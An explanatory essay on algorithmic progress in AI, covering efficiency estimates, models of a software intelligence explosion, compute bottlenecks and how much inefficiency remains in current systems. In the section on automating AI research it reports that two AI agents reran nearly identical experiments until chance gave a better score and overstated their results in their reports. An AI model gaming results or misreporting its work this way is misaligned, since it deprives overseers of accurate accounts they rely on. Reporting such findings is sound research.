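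In some fields, researchers can test the mixed cases directly. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment with SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Solvers from 2019 running on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on computers from 2019. Better solvers alone therefore helped about as much as better computers alone, although this does not show how much of the gain from having both came from each.

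The answer also depends on which models we compare. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. At the frontier, compute explained 80% to 90% of the results. The best model of the last period used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best of the first, while methods that spread through the field improved efficiency 7.5-fold.

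Better methods mattered much more for small models. The compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro (after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold among major developers, and about 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included small developers. Whether progress seems to have come mainly from scaling or from better design therefore depends on whether one looks at the most capable models or at those that perform adequately with the least compute. The Mertens regression assigns each period a single efficiency gain at every scale, so it cannot measure how much of the gain at the frontier depended on more compute and better methods together.

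### Five kinds of progress

The phrase "algorithmic progress" covers very different activities, and Byrnes divides them into five categories.

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Architecture, optimiser, tokenizer | Under 10 times since 2018, beyond a well-tuned Transformer |
| Longer context | Attention that needs less memory, cheap ways to adapt a model to longer texts | Probably very important, but not quantified |
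| Optimisation for particular hardware | FlashAttention, lower-precision numbers, dividing work among chips | Sometimes large, but with a ceiling |
| Better data | Expert-written, filtered or AI-generated text | Important, but not quantified overall |
| New abilities | Following instructions, step-by-step reasoning, images, tools | Not measurable as efficiency |

He gets his rough figure for the core algorithm by multiplying three factors. He allows 3 for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5 for five changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and 2 for everything they left out. The product is at most 9, or about 1.3-fold a year.

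Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that progress was about fourfold a year, which would compound to a 16,000-fold gain over seven years. Byrnes allows for slower progress in earlier years but thinks Amodei's view still implies at least a 3,000-fold gain, and he finds that impossible to reconcile with the inventions he knows of.

He suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a developer's chips spend 60% of their capacity on useful work. The developer buys more chips, coordination problems lower this to 40%, and engineers restore it to 60%. They may report a 1.5-fold improvement, but a forecaster who has already counted all the new chips at 60% should not also multiply by 1.5.

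Amodei knows a leading developer's unpublished methods, while Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models. Amodei also used a broader definition, which included running models more efficiently on the hardware and perhaps improvements in the hardware itself, so the two estimates conflict less than they seem to. A 1.3-fold yearly gain from the core algorithm could be part of a much faster improvement in what a developer gets for its money.

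Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000 (32 chips for 168 hours at $8 an hour). Nanochat costs $73, using eight newer chips for three hours. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, which is a halving time of nine months. Byrnes suggests this split:

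600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (optimisation) × 8 (better data)

Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys about 30% more computation each year, which independently supports the factor of 6, since seven years of that growth gives 1.3⁷, or 6.3. The other three factors are guesses that have to multiply to 100 to give the right total, and 10 × 5 × 2 would fit just as well. The check shows that a modest gain from the core algorithm is compatible with a very large fall in cost, but it doesn't show that Byrnes has the right proportions.

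### Gains from better data

A later experiment supports his view that data mattered more than the learning algorithm, at least in small models. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* combines seven public model recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, with seven public text collections from the same years. The earliest collection has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to. The latest draws on far more of the internet, and a trained classifier selected the text likely to improve a model.

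The experimenters trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Changing only the data improved efficiency 12-fold, and changing only the recipe improved it 3.7-fold. Byrnes had guessed 8-fold for data and 5-fold for the recipe.

The gains from the recipe and the data are mostly independent in the sense that adding a separate effect for each explains 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold, but changing both together improved efficiency only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Gundlach and colleagues also found that combining several improvements to the Transformer gave less than the product of their separate gains.

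Better data may matter less at the frontier. A small model has little capacity, so developers have to choose its text carefully, while a large one can learn from a lot of mediocre text. Heavy filtering can even hurt a large model, because it leaves so little text that the model has to train on it many times. The experiment also understates the value of improvements that keep very large training runs from failing, since none of its runs was large enough to need them.

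Some gains from data depend on uncounted compute. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original BERT model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. That apparent thirtyfold gain leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which had to come first. Epoch AI notes that distillation lets developers reach an existing capability with less compute, but not a higher one. If the largest models stopped growing, small models could catch up for a while but would then have no better models to learn from.

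Ho and colleagues could not separate better data from better use of the same data, so their eight-month halving time includes both.

### Newer estimates and post-training

Loss curves mostly don't measure the effects of post-training, the work developers do after the initial training on text. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models gave a roughly tenfold gain on difficult science and mathematics tests, not counting the extra compute they use for each answer. Developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to estimate a reliable trend.

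Newer studies therefore use benchmark scores, which capture some of these gains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts models on a common scale even when their scores come from different benchmarks. Its main method gives a sixfold gain a year, and two alternatives give tenfold and twentyfold gains.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety organisation MIRI, takes a simpler approach. It picks out the models that reached each level of capability with less compute than any before them, and measures how fast the required compute fell. The median fall across levels is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is 60-fold.

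A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objects that its result comes mostly from two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people think their developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily be more efficient even if the best methods had hardly improved. Epoch AI gives a more extreme example of how such comparisons can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year.

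| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Public recipes and data at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.6 | 1.5–1.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Selected inventions as compute grew, 2012–2023 | 2.2 | not given |
| Ho and colleagues | Initial training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Methods shared across the field, 2022–2025 | about 3.5 | not given |
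| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly initial training, benchmark scores | 6 | 2–50 |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess in 2026 | 10 | 2–50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, best guess | 20 | 2–200 |

The range for Ho and colleagues comes from Epoch AI's later recalculation with updated data. The 3.5 figure is the yearly multiplier that produces a 7.5-fold gain over 1.6 years, the time between the midpoints of the first and last periods. The ranges use different confidence levels.

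The estimates rise partly because they measure more. The lowest covers only public methods at one small scale, while the highest includes distillation, post-training and the correction of other developers' inefficiency. The low estimates are relevant to what would happen if compute stopped growing, because they come closest to holding compute fixed. But they omit post-training, which has recently been one of the main sources of progress.

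### Could AI research speed up on a fixed stock of chips?

So far, human researchers have produced most of the improvements in AI software. If AI systems could do all of this research, better software would mean more and better AI researchers, which would improve the software further. A software intelligence explosion is a period in which this feedback makes progress faster and faster without new hardware.

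Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reduce the question to one number, r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times AI software doubles in capacity when the total research ever done doubles. Research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, so each doubling of the software takes more work than the last. But each doubling also doubles the output of the AI researchers. The time that one doubling takes, as a fraction of the time for the one before, is

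2^(1/r) / 2

The top of the fraction is the growth in the work required, and the bottom is the growth in the research output.

If r is 1, these effects cancel and every doubling takes equally long. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the last, and progress slows. If r is 3, each takes 63% as long as the last. If the first doubling took a month, the next four would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the whole series would finish in under three months. But it would stop earlier, because r has to fall as the software approaches its efficiency frontier on those chips. An explosion therefore needs r above 1 and software far enough from that frontier to keep improving.

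Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Their central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 3.5 for SAT solvers. Allowing for new capabilities and improvements after training, they put r for AI software at roughly 1 to 4.

These estimates credit all the measured progress to research, although some of it came from larger training runs. For example, an estimate of 1.4 might assume that software efficiency doubled every 7 months. If it would have doubled only every 13 months at fixed compute, the same research effort implies an r of about 0.75, which means progress would slow down instead of exploding. The estimates could also be too low. Eth and Davidson use the threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues found, and using Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold instead would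 roughly double r.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

A common objection is that AI researchers would soon run out of compute for experiments. A million researchers with the same chips as before might have many more ideas but no way to test most of them. Whether this stops the feedback depends on how easily better thinking can substitute for more experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the growth of algorithm quality, A, by

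dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F(K, L)^λ

K is the compute available for research, L is the amount of skilled labour, and F combines them into research effort. The constant θ sets the overall pace, φ measures how earlier progress affects later progress, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel get in one another's way.

Whether an explosion can occur with fixed compute depends on the elasticity of substitution between K and L. If it is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough that an explosion occurs whenever φ + λ is greater than 1, which is the same threshold as r = 1. If it is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort however many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires φ to be above 1, so that proportional improvements get easier as algorithms get better. In that case a human team of constant size would also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

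One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is based on spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, these companies used much more of it per employee. That gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour and compute can easily replace each other.

The result reverses if research requires experiments close to the size of the largest models. Compute became cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

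The data are not enough to tell which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and the study assumes that every company always used one-third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a particular problem for the second version, because a constant ratio fixes the number of large experiments in advance.

Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. That helps with experiments of a fixed difficulty, but Whitfill and Wu point out that the same improvements also raise the effective size of the frontier model. If a company has enough compute for one frontier-scale experiment today, it will still have enough for only one after better algorithms make both the experiment and the frontier model ten times as effective. The company gains only if it learns to predict frontier-scale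 results from smaller experiments.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes three uses of compute: running experiments, running the AI researchers, and training new models. Any of these could become a bottleneck. Scale-dependent methods create a bottleneck in training even if experiments need no compute, because a new method may help little until someone uses it in a larger run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explicitly leaves both the experiment and the training bottlenecks out of its model. A favourable result from such a model shows that AI labour could replace human labour, but it doesn't show that fixed compute would be enough.

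Data might also become scarce. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that this would slow the feedback but probably not stop it from accelerating. Coordination is another possible limit, since millions of AI researchers would have to divide their work and combine the results. A report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* argues that this could delay an explosion even after AI systems can do all the research.

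After considering scale-dependence, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study and wrote Epoch AI's newer essay, came to think a software intelligence explosion was less likely. He still puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%.

### Forecasts and caps at fixed compute

Scale-dependence could either lower or raise forecasts of progress at fixed compute. It could lower them because past progress at fixed compute was slower than people thought, with a halving time of 13 months instead of 7 or 8. If the future resembles the past, progress without more compute will also be slower than expected.

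The case for raising them is that the future may not resemble the past. Forethought suggests picturing a separate pool of possible improvements at each scale of compute. If developers first scaled up to 10³² FLOP and then stopped, AI researchers might find many methods that were useless or undetectable at 10²⁷ FLOP. The number of methods people found at smaller scales is weak evidence of how many there would be at the larger one.

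The argument for a lower forecast is based on measurements, although researchers had to extrapolate them a long way, while the argument for a higher one is based mostly on not knowing what happens at larger scales. That uncertainty is a good reason to widen the forecast's range but a weak reason to raise its central value.

For governments, this matters most for caps on training runs. One proposed international agreement would limit runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, and it assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. After ten years, a run at the cap would then be as effective as one of about 6×10²⁸ FLOP today, so the proposal also restricts research on algorithms. If the compute needed halved every 13 months instead, the equivalent would be about 6×10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times less. That halving time comes from a calculation at 10¹⁸ FLOP and could be quite different at 10²⁴.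 But if most algorithmic improvements depend on scale, a cap restrains AI for longer and the case for restricting research is weaker.

*AI 2040* proposes letting training runs grow to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing the improvement of algorithms. Forethought doubts that this would work, because larger runs make scale-dependent methods easier to notice. If nobody had invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale, and someone would probably discover it.

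A cap would also have to cover more than the initial training, because developers can improve a model with reinforcement learning, better data or more compute for each answer. Josephson points out that methods that work at every scale also make a threshold hard to choose, because models below it keep getting more capable.

### Progress with less compute

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, is the best-known case of progress under limited compute. US export controls kept DeepSeek from buying the most powerful chips. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million on the more powerful H100, about 11 times as many. DeepSeek-V3 still performed like a frontier model. Josephson attributes this to a mixture-of-experts design, a form of attention that needs less memory, and calculations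 that use lower-precision numbers where possible.

The factor of 11 overstates the improvement in algorithms. It comes from a comparison with Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models that critics call inefficient. It also partly reflects DeepSeek's use of lower-precision numbers, which let a chip perform more operations each hour but don't reduce the number of operations needed. And it covers only the final run, leaving out DeepSeek's experiments and earlier models. Across all of DeepSeek's models in their sample, Mertens and colleagues estimate that it used compute only 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did.

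DeepSeek's compute was limited, but it wasn't held at the level of an earlier period. Its training run of nearly three million chip-hours would have been enormous a few years before, and Josephson says the company's most valuable methods work best at large scale. The case shows that a developer with much less compute than its rivals can stay close to them, but DeepSeek could also learn from methods that better-equipped laboratories had already tested.

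OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into post-training a smaller model. In early 2026, Epoch AI observed that capabilities across the field had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and it considered better data a more likely explanation than scale-dependent algorithms. This is direct evidence that progress does not stop as soon as the largest training runs stop growing. However, one year is too short to show how long progress could continue this way, and developers were still adding compute for experiments and for running their models.

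## How much inefficiency remains in current AI systems?

Evidence can establish a minimum for how much inefficiency remains in current AI systems, but rarely a maximum. If someone trains an equally good model with half the compute, the old method used at least twice as much as it needed, and an even better method may exist. The usual reason for thinking that the remaining inefficiency is large is that people learn language from far less text than any leading model does.

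### How much text do people need?

Children hear an estimated 2 to 7 million words a year, according to the organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on about as much text as a child encounters. At that rate, a 20-year-old has heard 40 to 140 million words, and reading for an hour a day over ten years would add about 55 million. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is more than 50,000 times the 195 million words that a person at the top of that range would have heard and read by 20.

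The gap between how much data people and language models learn from is much smaller if people's thoughts count as data. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell estimates that a person gets 10 billion tokens in 30 years, based on how fast people think rather than how many words they hear or read. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on about 1,500 times as many tokens.

People also learn by seeing and acting. Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times the text used to train the largest language models of 2024. But much of that data is repetitive, and children who are blind from birth still learn to speak fluently. Action may matter more, because a child can ask a question or drop a cup to see what happens, while a model in its initial training can't choose what it reads. If that explains part of the gap between people and models, a model that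 chose its own data could close some of it.

Another objection is that a newborn brain already benefits from half a billion years of evolution. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to list the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, but it could hold a very good learning method. That would explain the gap but not remove it, because inherited structure is part of the brain's design, and engineers who worked out what it does could build it into a machine.

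Some of the gap is not inefficiency, because language models learn facts from thousands of specialised fields in dozens of languages, and no learner can pick up a fact that its data do not contain. The comparison is therefore fairest for grammar and reasoning and least fair for general knowledge.

Part of the difference may come from Cannell's choice between a brain-sized model that learns from one lifetime of data and a model 100 times smaller that learns for much longer with the same compute. The Chinchilla scaling law gives a rough estimate of how well a Transformer would perform in each case.

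| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized, one lifetime | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 6×10²⁴ | 0.66 |
| 100 times smaller, 100 lifetimes | 10¹² | 10¹² | 6×10²⁴ | 0.21 |
| Small model for comparison | 3×10⁹ | 5×10¹⁰ | 9×10²⁰ | 0.66 |

A Transformer that divided its compute budget the way the brain does would need almost 7,000 times as much compute as the small model in the last row to reach the same loss. People reason much better than a model of that size, so a brain probably learns more from each word than a Transformer of any size would. This calculation extends the law far beyond the models used to fit it, but it suggests that brains and language models differ in how they learn as well as in how they divide their compute.

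### Using compute to save data

For years, developers had little reason to use training text efficiently because they could collect more. That is changing as compute grows faster than the supply of good text. In 2025, Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford University asked how well a model could learn from a fixed 200 million tokens if compute were unlimited.

Repeating the text many times or enlarging the model eventually made the model memorise the text instead of learning general patterns. Much stronger weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters towards zero during training, prevented this, and the best setting was about 30 times the usual one. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. With both changes, ever larger and more numerous models were estimated to approach a loss that the standard method needed 5.17 times as much text to match.

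The team then trained a single model to imitate the predictions of the group of models. It was an eighth of the group's size and kept 83% of the gain from averaging.

So training used at least five times as much data as it needed, and two of the remedies, weight decay and averaging, are decades old. Developers had missed the right settings because they were optimising for compute. But the gain is small compared with humans' 50,000-fold advantage, and it takes a great deal of compute to obtain. A developer with plenty of text would do better to train once on fresh data.

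### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun contest gives an unusually complete record of how people remove inefficiency from one task. Entrants all use eight H100 chips to train a language model with 124 million parameters until its loss on a set of web text falls to 3.28, and the fastest time wins.

The records up to November 2024 come from the contest's own list, as reproduced in BlinkDL's *RWKV-7*. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* covers 2025, and *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes a record from May 2026. The final time in the table comes from Wang (2026), who reported that an automated research project set it.

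| Date | Record | Changes since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | Starting point, a copy of GPT-2 with better data |
| June 2024 | 31.4 min | Newer architecture, better learning rate |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon, a new optimiser |
| 10 November 2024 | 7.2 min | Shortcuts between layers, lower precision, newer software |
| January 2025 | about 3 min | Many smaller changes |
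| October 2025 | 2 min 20 s | Better choice of text, changing attention windows |
| May 2026 | 81.2 s | Dozens of further records |
| June 2026 | 77.3 s | Automated research |

In a popular contest to speed up language model training, training became about 35 times faster in two years on identical chips. Progress slowed sharply, from a 15-fold gain in the first eight months to a 2.3-fold gain in the next 17. The record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, and one commenter recalled that people thought the contest had saturated. The record then fell another 20% in three months, mostly through the work of a hobbyist who had been studying language models for about six months. So even in a popular contest, a six-month plateau was poor evidence that the frontier was close.

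Better use of the hardware explains only part of the 35-fold gain. The original program processed 10 billion tokens in 45 minutes. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 2.8×10¹⁵ operations a second, or 35% of the chips' peak speed with 16-bit numbers. Perfect use of the chips could have made the program only 2.9 times faster, or about 5.7 times if every calculation used 8-bit numbers. The remaining gain, at least sixfold, must have come from needing fewer operations.

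The early records fit this. By the time training took 7.8 minutes, the program needed 1.7 billion tokens instead of 10 billion. Both time and text had fallen almost sixfold, so the chips were processing text no faster than at the start. Engineers had made speed improvements, but these only offset the extra work that the better methods required. For example, Byrnes notes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that upgrading PyTorch, the software library that runs the training, made it 9% faster.

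The hobbyist estimated how much time each change saved in the later fall to 2 minutes 20 seconds. The estimates add up to about 19 seconds for changes to the learning method and about 9 for engineering changes. The division is not clear-cut, because one learning change, updating some parameters only every other step, saves four seconds largely by reducing traffic between chips. Counting it as engineering would make the totals almost equal, at about 15 and 13 seconds. One engineering change, moving the number of certain minor parameters from 64 to 56 or 72, saved about 1.5 seconds, perhaps because of how the chips read memory, though the cause has not been firmly established.

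The starting point also overstates the inefficiency. It was close to a 2019 design, and several of the early gains came from adopting methods other researchers had already published. Not all the gains carry over to larger models, either. The October 2024 version was between 3.4 and 3.8 times as fast as the original, but when entrants applied it to a model 12 times larger, it cut the cost of matching GPT-2 on a reasoning test by a factor of 2.5.

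### A tight local optimum

The team that set the May 2026 record tried a couple of dozen ideas, and most made training worse. Several newer optimisers failed because they rely on slowly changing averages, which need more than the contest's roughly 1,500 steps to become useful. They might have helped in a longer run, so methods that would be valuable at the frontier can fail in a contest with a short, fixed target.

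In a Transformer, each token's attention output includes some information that the token already carries. The successful idea was to subtract this redundant part. The team first subtracted it at full strength and narrowly missed the target loss. They then let the model learn how much to subtract in each part of the network, which added only 36 parameters. This saved 30 of 1,440 training steps, or about 0.6 seconds.

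*modded nanoGPT WR* concludes that the program is a tight local optimum, but only in directions that earlier entrants had explored. A replacement for an existing component has to beat a version that people have tuned for months, whereas an addition only has to improve the program.

Many small improvements may also go undetected. With eight test runs, the team could not reliably detect a change in loss below about 0.0014, equivalent to about 11 training steps, or 0.8% of the run. A hundred improvements of that size would more than halve the training time if they all still worked when combined. Natural selection is limited in the same way at the drift barrier, where a mutation's benefit is too small to stand out from chance.

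### Retesting new optimisers

New methods can also look better than they are. An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a network's parameters during training, and most developers have long used AdamW. Papers proposing alternatives often report training models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW does. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that many of these papers had compared a carefully tuned new optimiser with a badly tuned AdamW.

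Many of the papers claiming gains over AdamW had copied their AdamW settings from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in those settings made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as most of the claimed gains.

Wen and colleagues then tested 11 optimisers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimiser by changing one setting at a time and keeping any change that clearly helped, until nothing improved. They then fitted a curve for how AdamW's loss falls with more training text, and used it to calculate how much text AdamW would need to match each of the others. AdamW never needed more than 1.4 times as much text. The best optimisers, including Muon, use matrix calculations to adjust many parameters together. Their advantage over AdamW fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, where they no longer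 improved average scores on other tasks. Extending the trend suggested that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on that trend in a later study, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They argue that the advantage fades only if researchers adjust the settings wrongly as models grow. They derived rules for how the learning rate should change with a network's width and depth, and reduced weight decay in proportion to width. With these rules, three matrix-based optimisers stayed close to 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly disappeared when the rules were wrong.

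Small errors matter because loss falls slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues point out that at a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to about a 40% difference in compute, which is as large as the whole advantage they report.

Neither study tested models close to the size of the largest ones, but Kimi K2's developers used a version of Muon for a trillion-parameter model, so at least one leading developer judged it worth using at scale. Still, a gain of 1.1 to 1.4 is modest after a decade in which researchers proposed many optimisers. The results suggest that little inefficiency remains in optimisers, at least for changes of the kind people have tried. They are not evidence about designs that would learn in some other way.

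### Small models that solve puzzles

The largest apparent inefficiencies show up when small networks built for one kind of problem outperform much larger language models. ARC is a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters. It solved 45% of the puzzles in the first version of ARC and 8% in a harder second version. DeepSeek-R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, solved about 16% and 1%.

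The tiny model has only two layers. It updates a set of working notes several times, uses them to improve its current answer, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times. Reusing the same layers gives it many steps of computation with few parameters. Training took about three days on four H100 chips, or roughly 300 chip-hours. The model on which DeepSeek-R1 is based took nearly 2.8 million chip-hours.

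But the tiny model can do almost nothing else. Its training data included hundreds of rearranged and recoloured versions of the example pairs from the test puzzles, though not the answers. The model also learns a separate label for each puzzle, so it cannot attempt a new one without more training. DeepSeek-R1 had no such preparation, and it can also write programs and translate French.

The organisation that runs ARC examined a similar 27-million-parameter system, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, and found that it learned little that carried over between puzzles. It solved 41% of the test puzzles after training on a broad collection of puzzles, and still solved 31% after training only on examples from the test puzzles. An ordinary Transformer of the same size came within about five percentage points of it, so the unusual architecture was not the main reason for its success.

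The best design can differ even between two kinds of puzzle. Replacing attention with a simpler component raised the Tiny Recursive Model's score on hard Sudoku puzzles from 75% to 87% but lowered its score on large mazes from 85% to zero.

These models do show that language models use far more compute on such puzzles than the puzzles require, but the same is true of multiplication, which a pocket calculator can do. Most of a large model's training goes toward learning a wide range of tasks, and nobody has shown that a small network can learn thousands of different tasks and remain as efficient. The best language models have since scored much higher on both versions of ARC.

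### Can AI agents find the missing improvements?

Automated searches by AI systems might reveal how many useful improvements, if any, remain. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 attempts by 18 AI models at a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps. They had no internet access, and some worked for more than a week.

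The best record claimed by humans was 2,600 steps. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to that record, and Claude Opus 5 came second with 2,920. None of the agents invented a fundamentally new method. Most found similar ideas, and the better agents tested them more carefully. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began to escape the local optimum by testing pairs of changes that each made training worse alone but helped when combined.

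AI agents found inventing a method much harder than tuning one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which human researchers had published in January 2026. The agents had never seen SDPO.

SDPO improves reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Suppose a model writes a program that crashes. The usual method uses only the fact that the attempt failed, which gives little information about which of several hundred tokens caused the failure. SDPO gives the same model the error message and has it recompute the probability of each token in its attempt. With the message, the model assigns lower probability to the faulty tokens and higher probability to better alternatives. Training then adjusts the model to make similar predictions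 without the message, so every token provides a training signal.

Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. With training time held equal, Sol achieved only 15%, apparently by using older methods it had already learned. Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance. Both agents reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their reports overstated the results.

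Newer models that seemed to remember the SDPO paper still fell short of its result. So part of the difficulty is making a good idea work, as well as coming up with it.

The existence of SDPO matters more to the question of remaining inefficiency than the agents' scores do. Developers spent heavily on reinforcement learning for language models throughout 2025, yet a better method that needed no new kind of chip or larger model was still available. Epoch AI compared scores and not compute, so the test did not measure how large the inefficiency was.

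Two of the strongest AI models of mid-2026 missed an improvement that certainly existed, so their chance of finding one was evidently low. The agents' failure is therefore no evidence that little inefficiency remains. Failures by better agents could be more informative.

### Estimates of the remaining room

The most reliable upper limit is on the gains from using existing chips better. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth with 8-bit numbers at about 20% of its chips' peak speed for such numbers (or 39% of their 16-bit peak), so perfect engineering could have made the same calculations at most about five times faster. Using numbers with fewer than 8 bits could increase the speed further.

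Estimates for the learning method itself are much less certain. Forethought's rough figure for all possible software improvements is a factor of a trillion. In a related study of how far a software intelligence explosion could go, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden assumed 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement from the point when AI can do all AI research. They based the range on how efficiently people learn and how much better than people a machine might become.

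Matching human efficiency would account for only a small part of a trillion-fold efficiency gain. Training Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Cannell estimates that a human brain uses 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP over 30 years, so if Grok 4 were about as capable as a person, matching human efficiency would save a factor of 50 to 5,000. The remaining factor of at least 200 million would have to come from learning more efficiently than people do. No existing system provides evidence for a gain of that size, but it is possible, since a machine could study only well-chosen material and would not have to grow from cells.

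Even the first factor is uncertain. Some people who have studied the question think the usual estimates of the brain's useful computation are 10 to 100 times too high, which would make the slack 10 to 100 times larger. The slack could also disappear if we measured a different resource. Cannell points out that a brain moves about one byte to or from memory per operation, while graphics chips move 100 to 1,000 times fewer. By that measure, Grok 4's training would have moved between 0.05 and 50 times as many bytes as a human brain moves in a lifetime.

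Forethought's separate estimate of a three-million-fold improvement in energy efficiency concerns hardware, and would come on top of any gain from software.

For some problems, mathematicians can calculate the efficiency frontier exactly. Any method that sorts a million names by comparing them in pairs needs about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, and good methods use about 20 million, which is within 10% of the minimum. Nobody has proved a similar minimum for learning to reason, which is why serious estimates of how much more efficient AI software could become can differ by ten orders of magnitude.

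## Could one undiscovered design still bring a large jump?

A large jump is possible even if language models are already close to the best their design class allows, because a different class could have a much higher ceiling. The human brain is the main evidence that such a class exists, but it is much weaker evidence that people will find one soon or that it would be cheap to run. Few past jumps have been as large as the one Byrnes and Yudkowsky expect.

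### The argument from the cortex

In mid-2025 no language model could build a billion-dollar company from scratch without human help. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, predicts that none ever will. People manage it with a brain that evolved on the African savannah, and the same unmodified brain also invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that brains have a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that language models lack.

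Byrnes thinks the undiscovered design is mainly in the cortex, which has about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. In his view, the cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout, which starts out random and learns from experience. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about how the layers work, but these contradict one another, and the simulations based on them have no practical use. A correct and complete theory would let someone write a program that does what the cortex does. Nobody can write such a program, so Byrnes thinks the algorithm is still undiscovered, even though the instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome.

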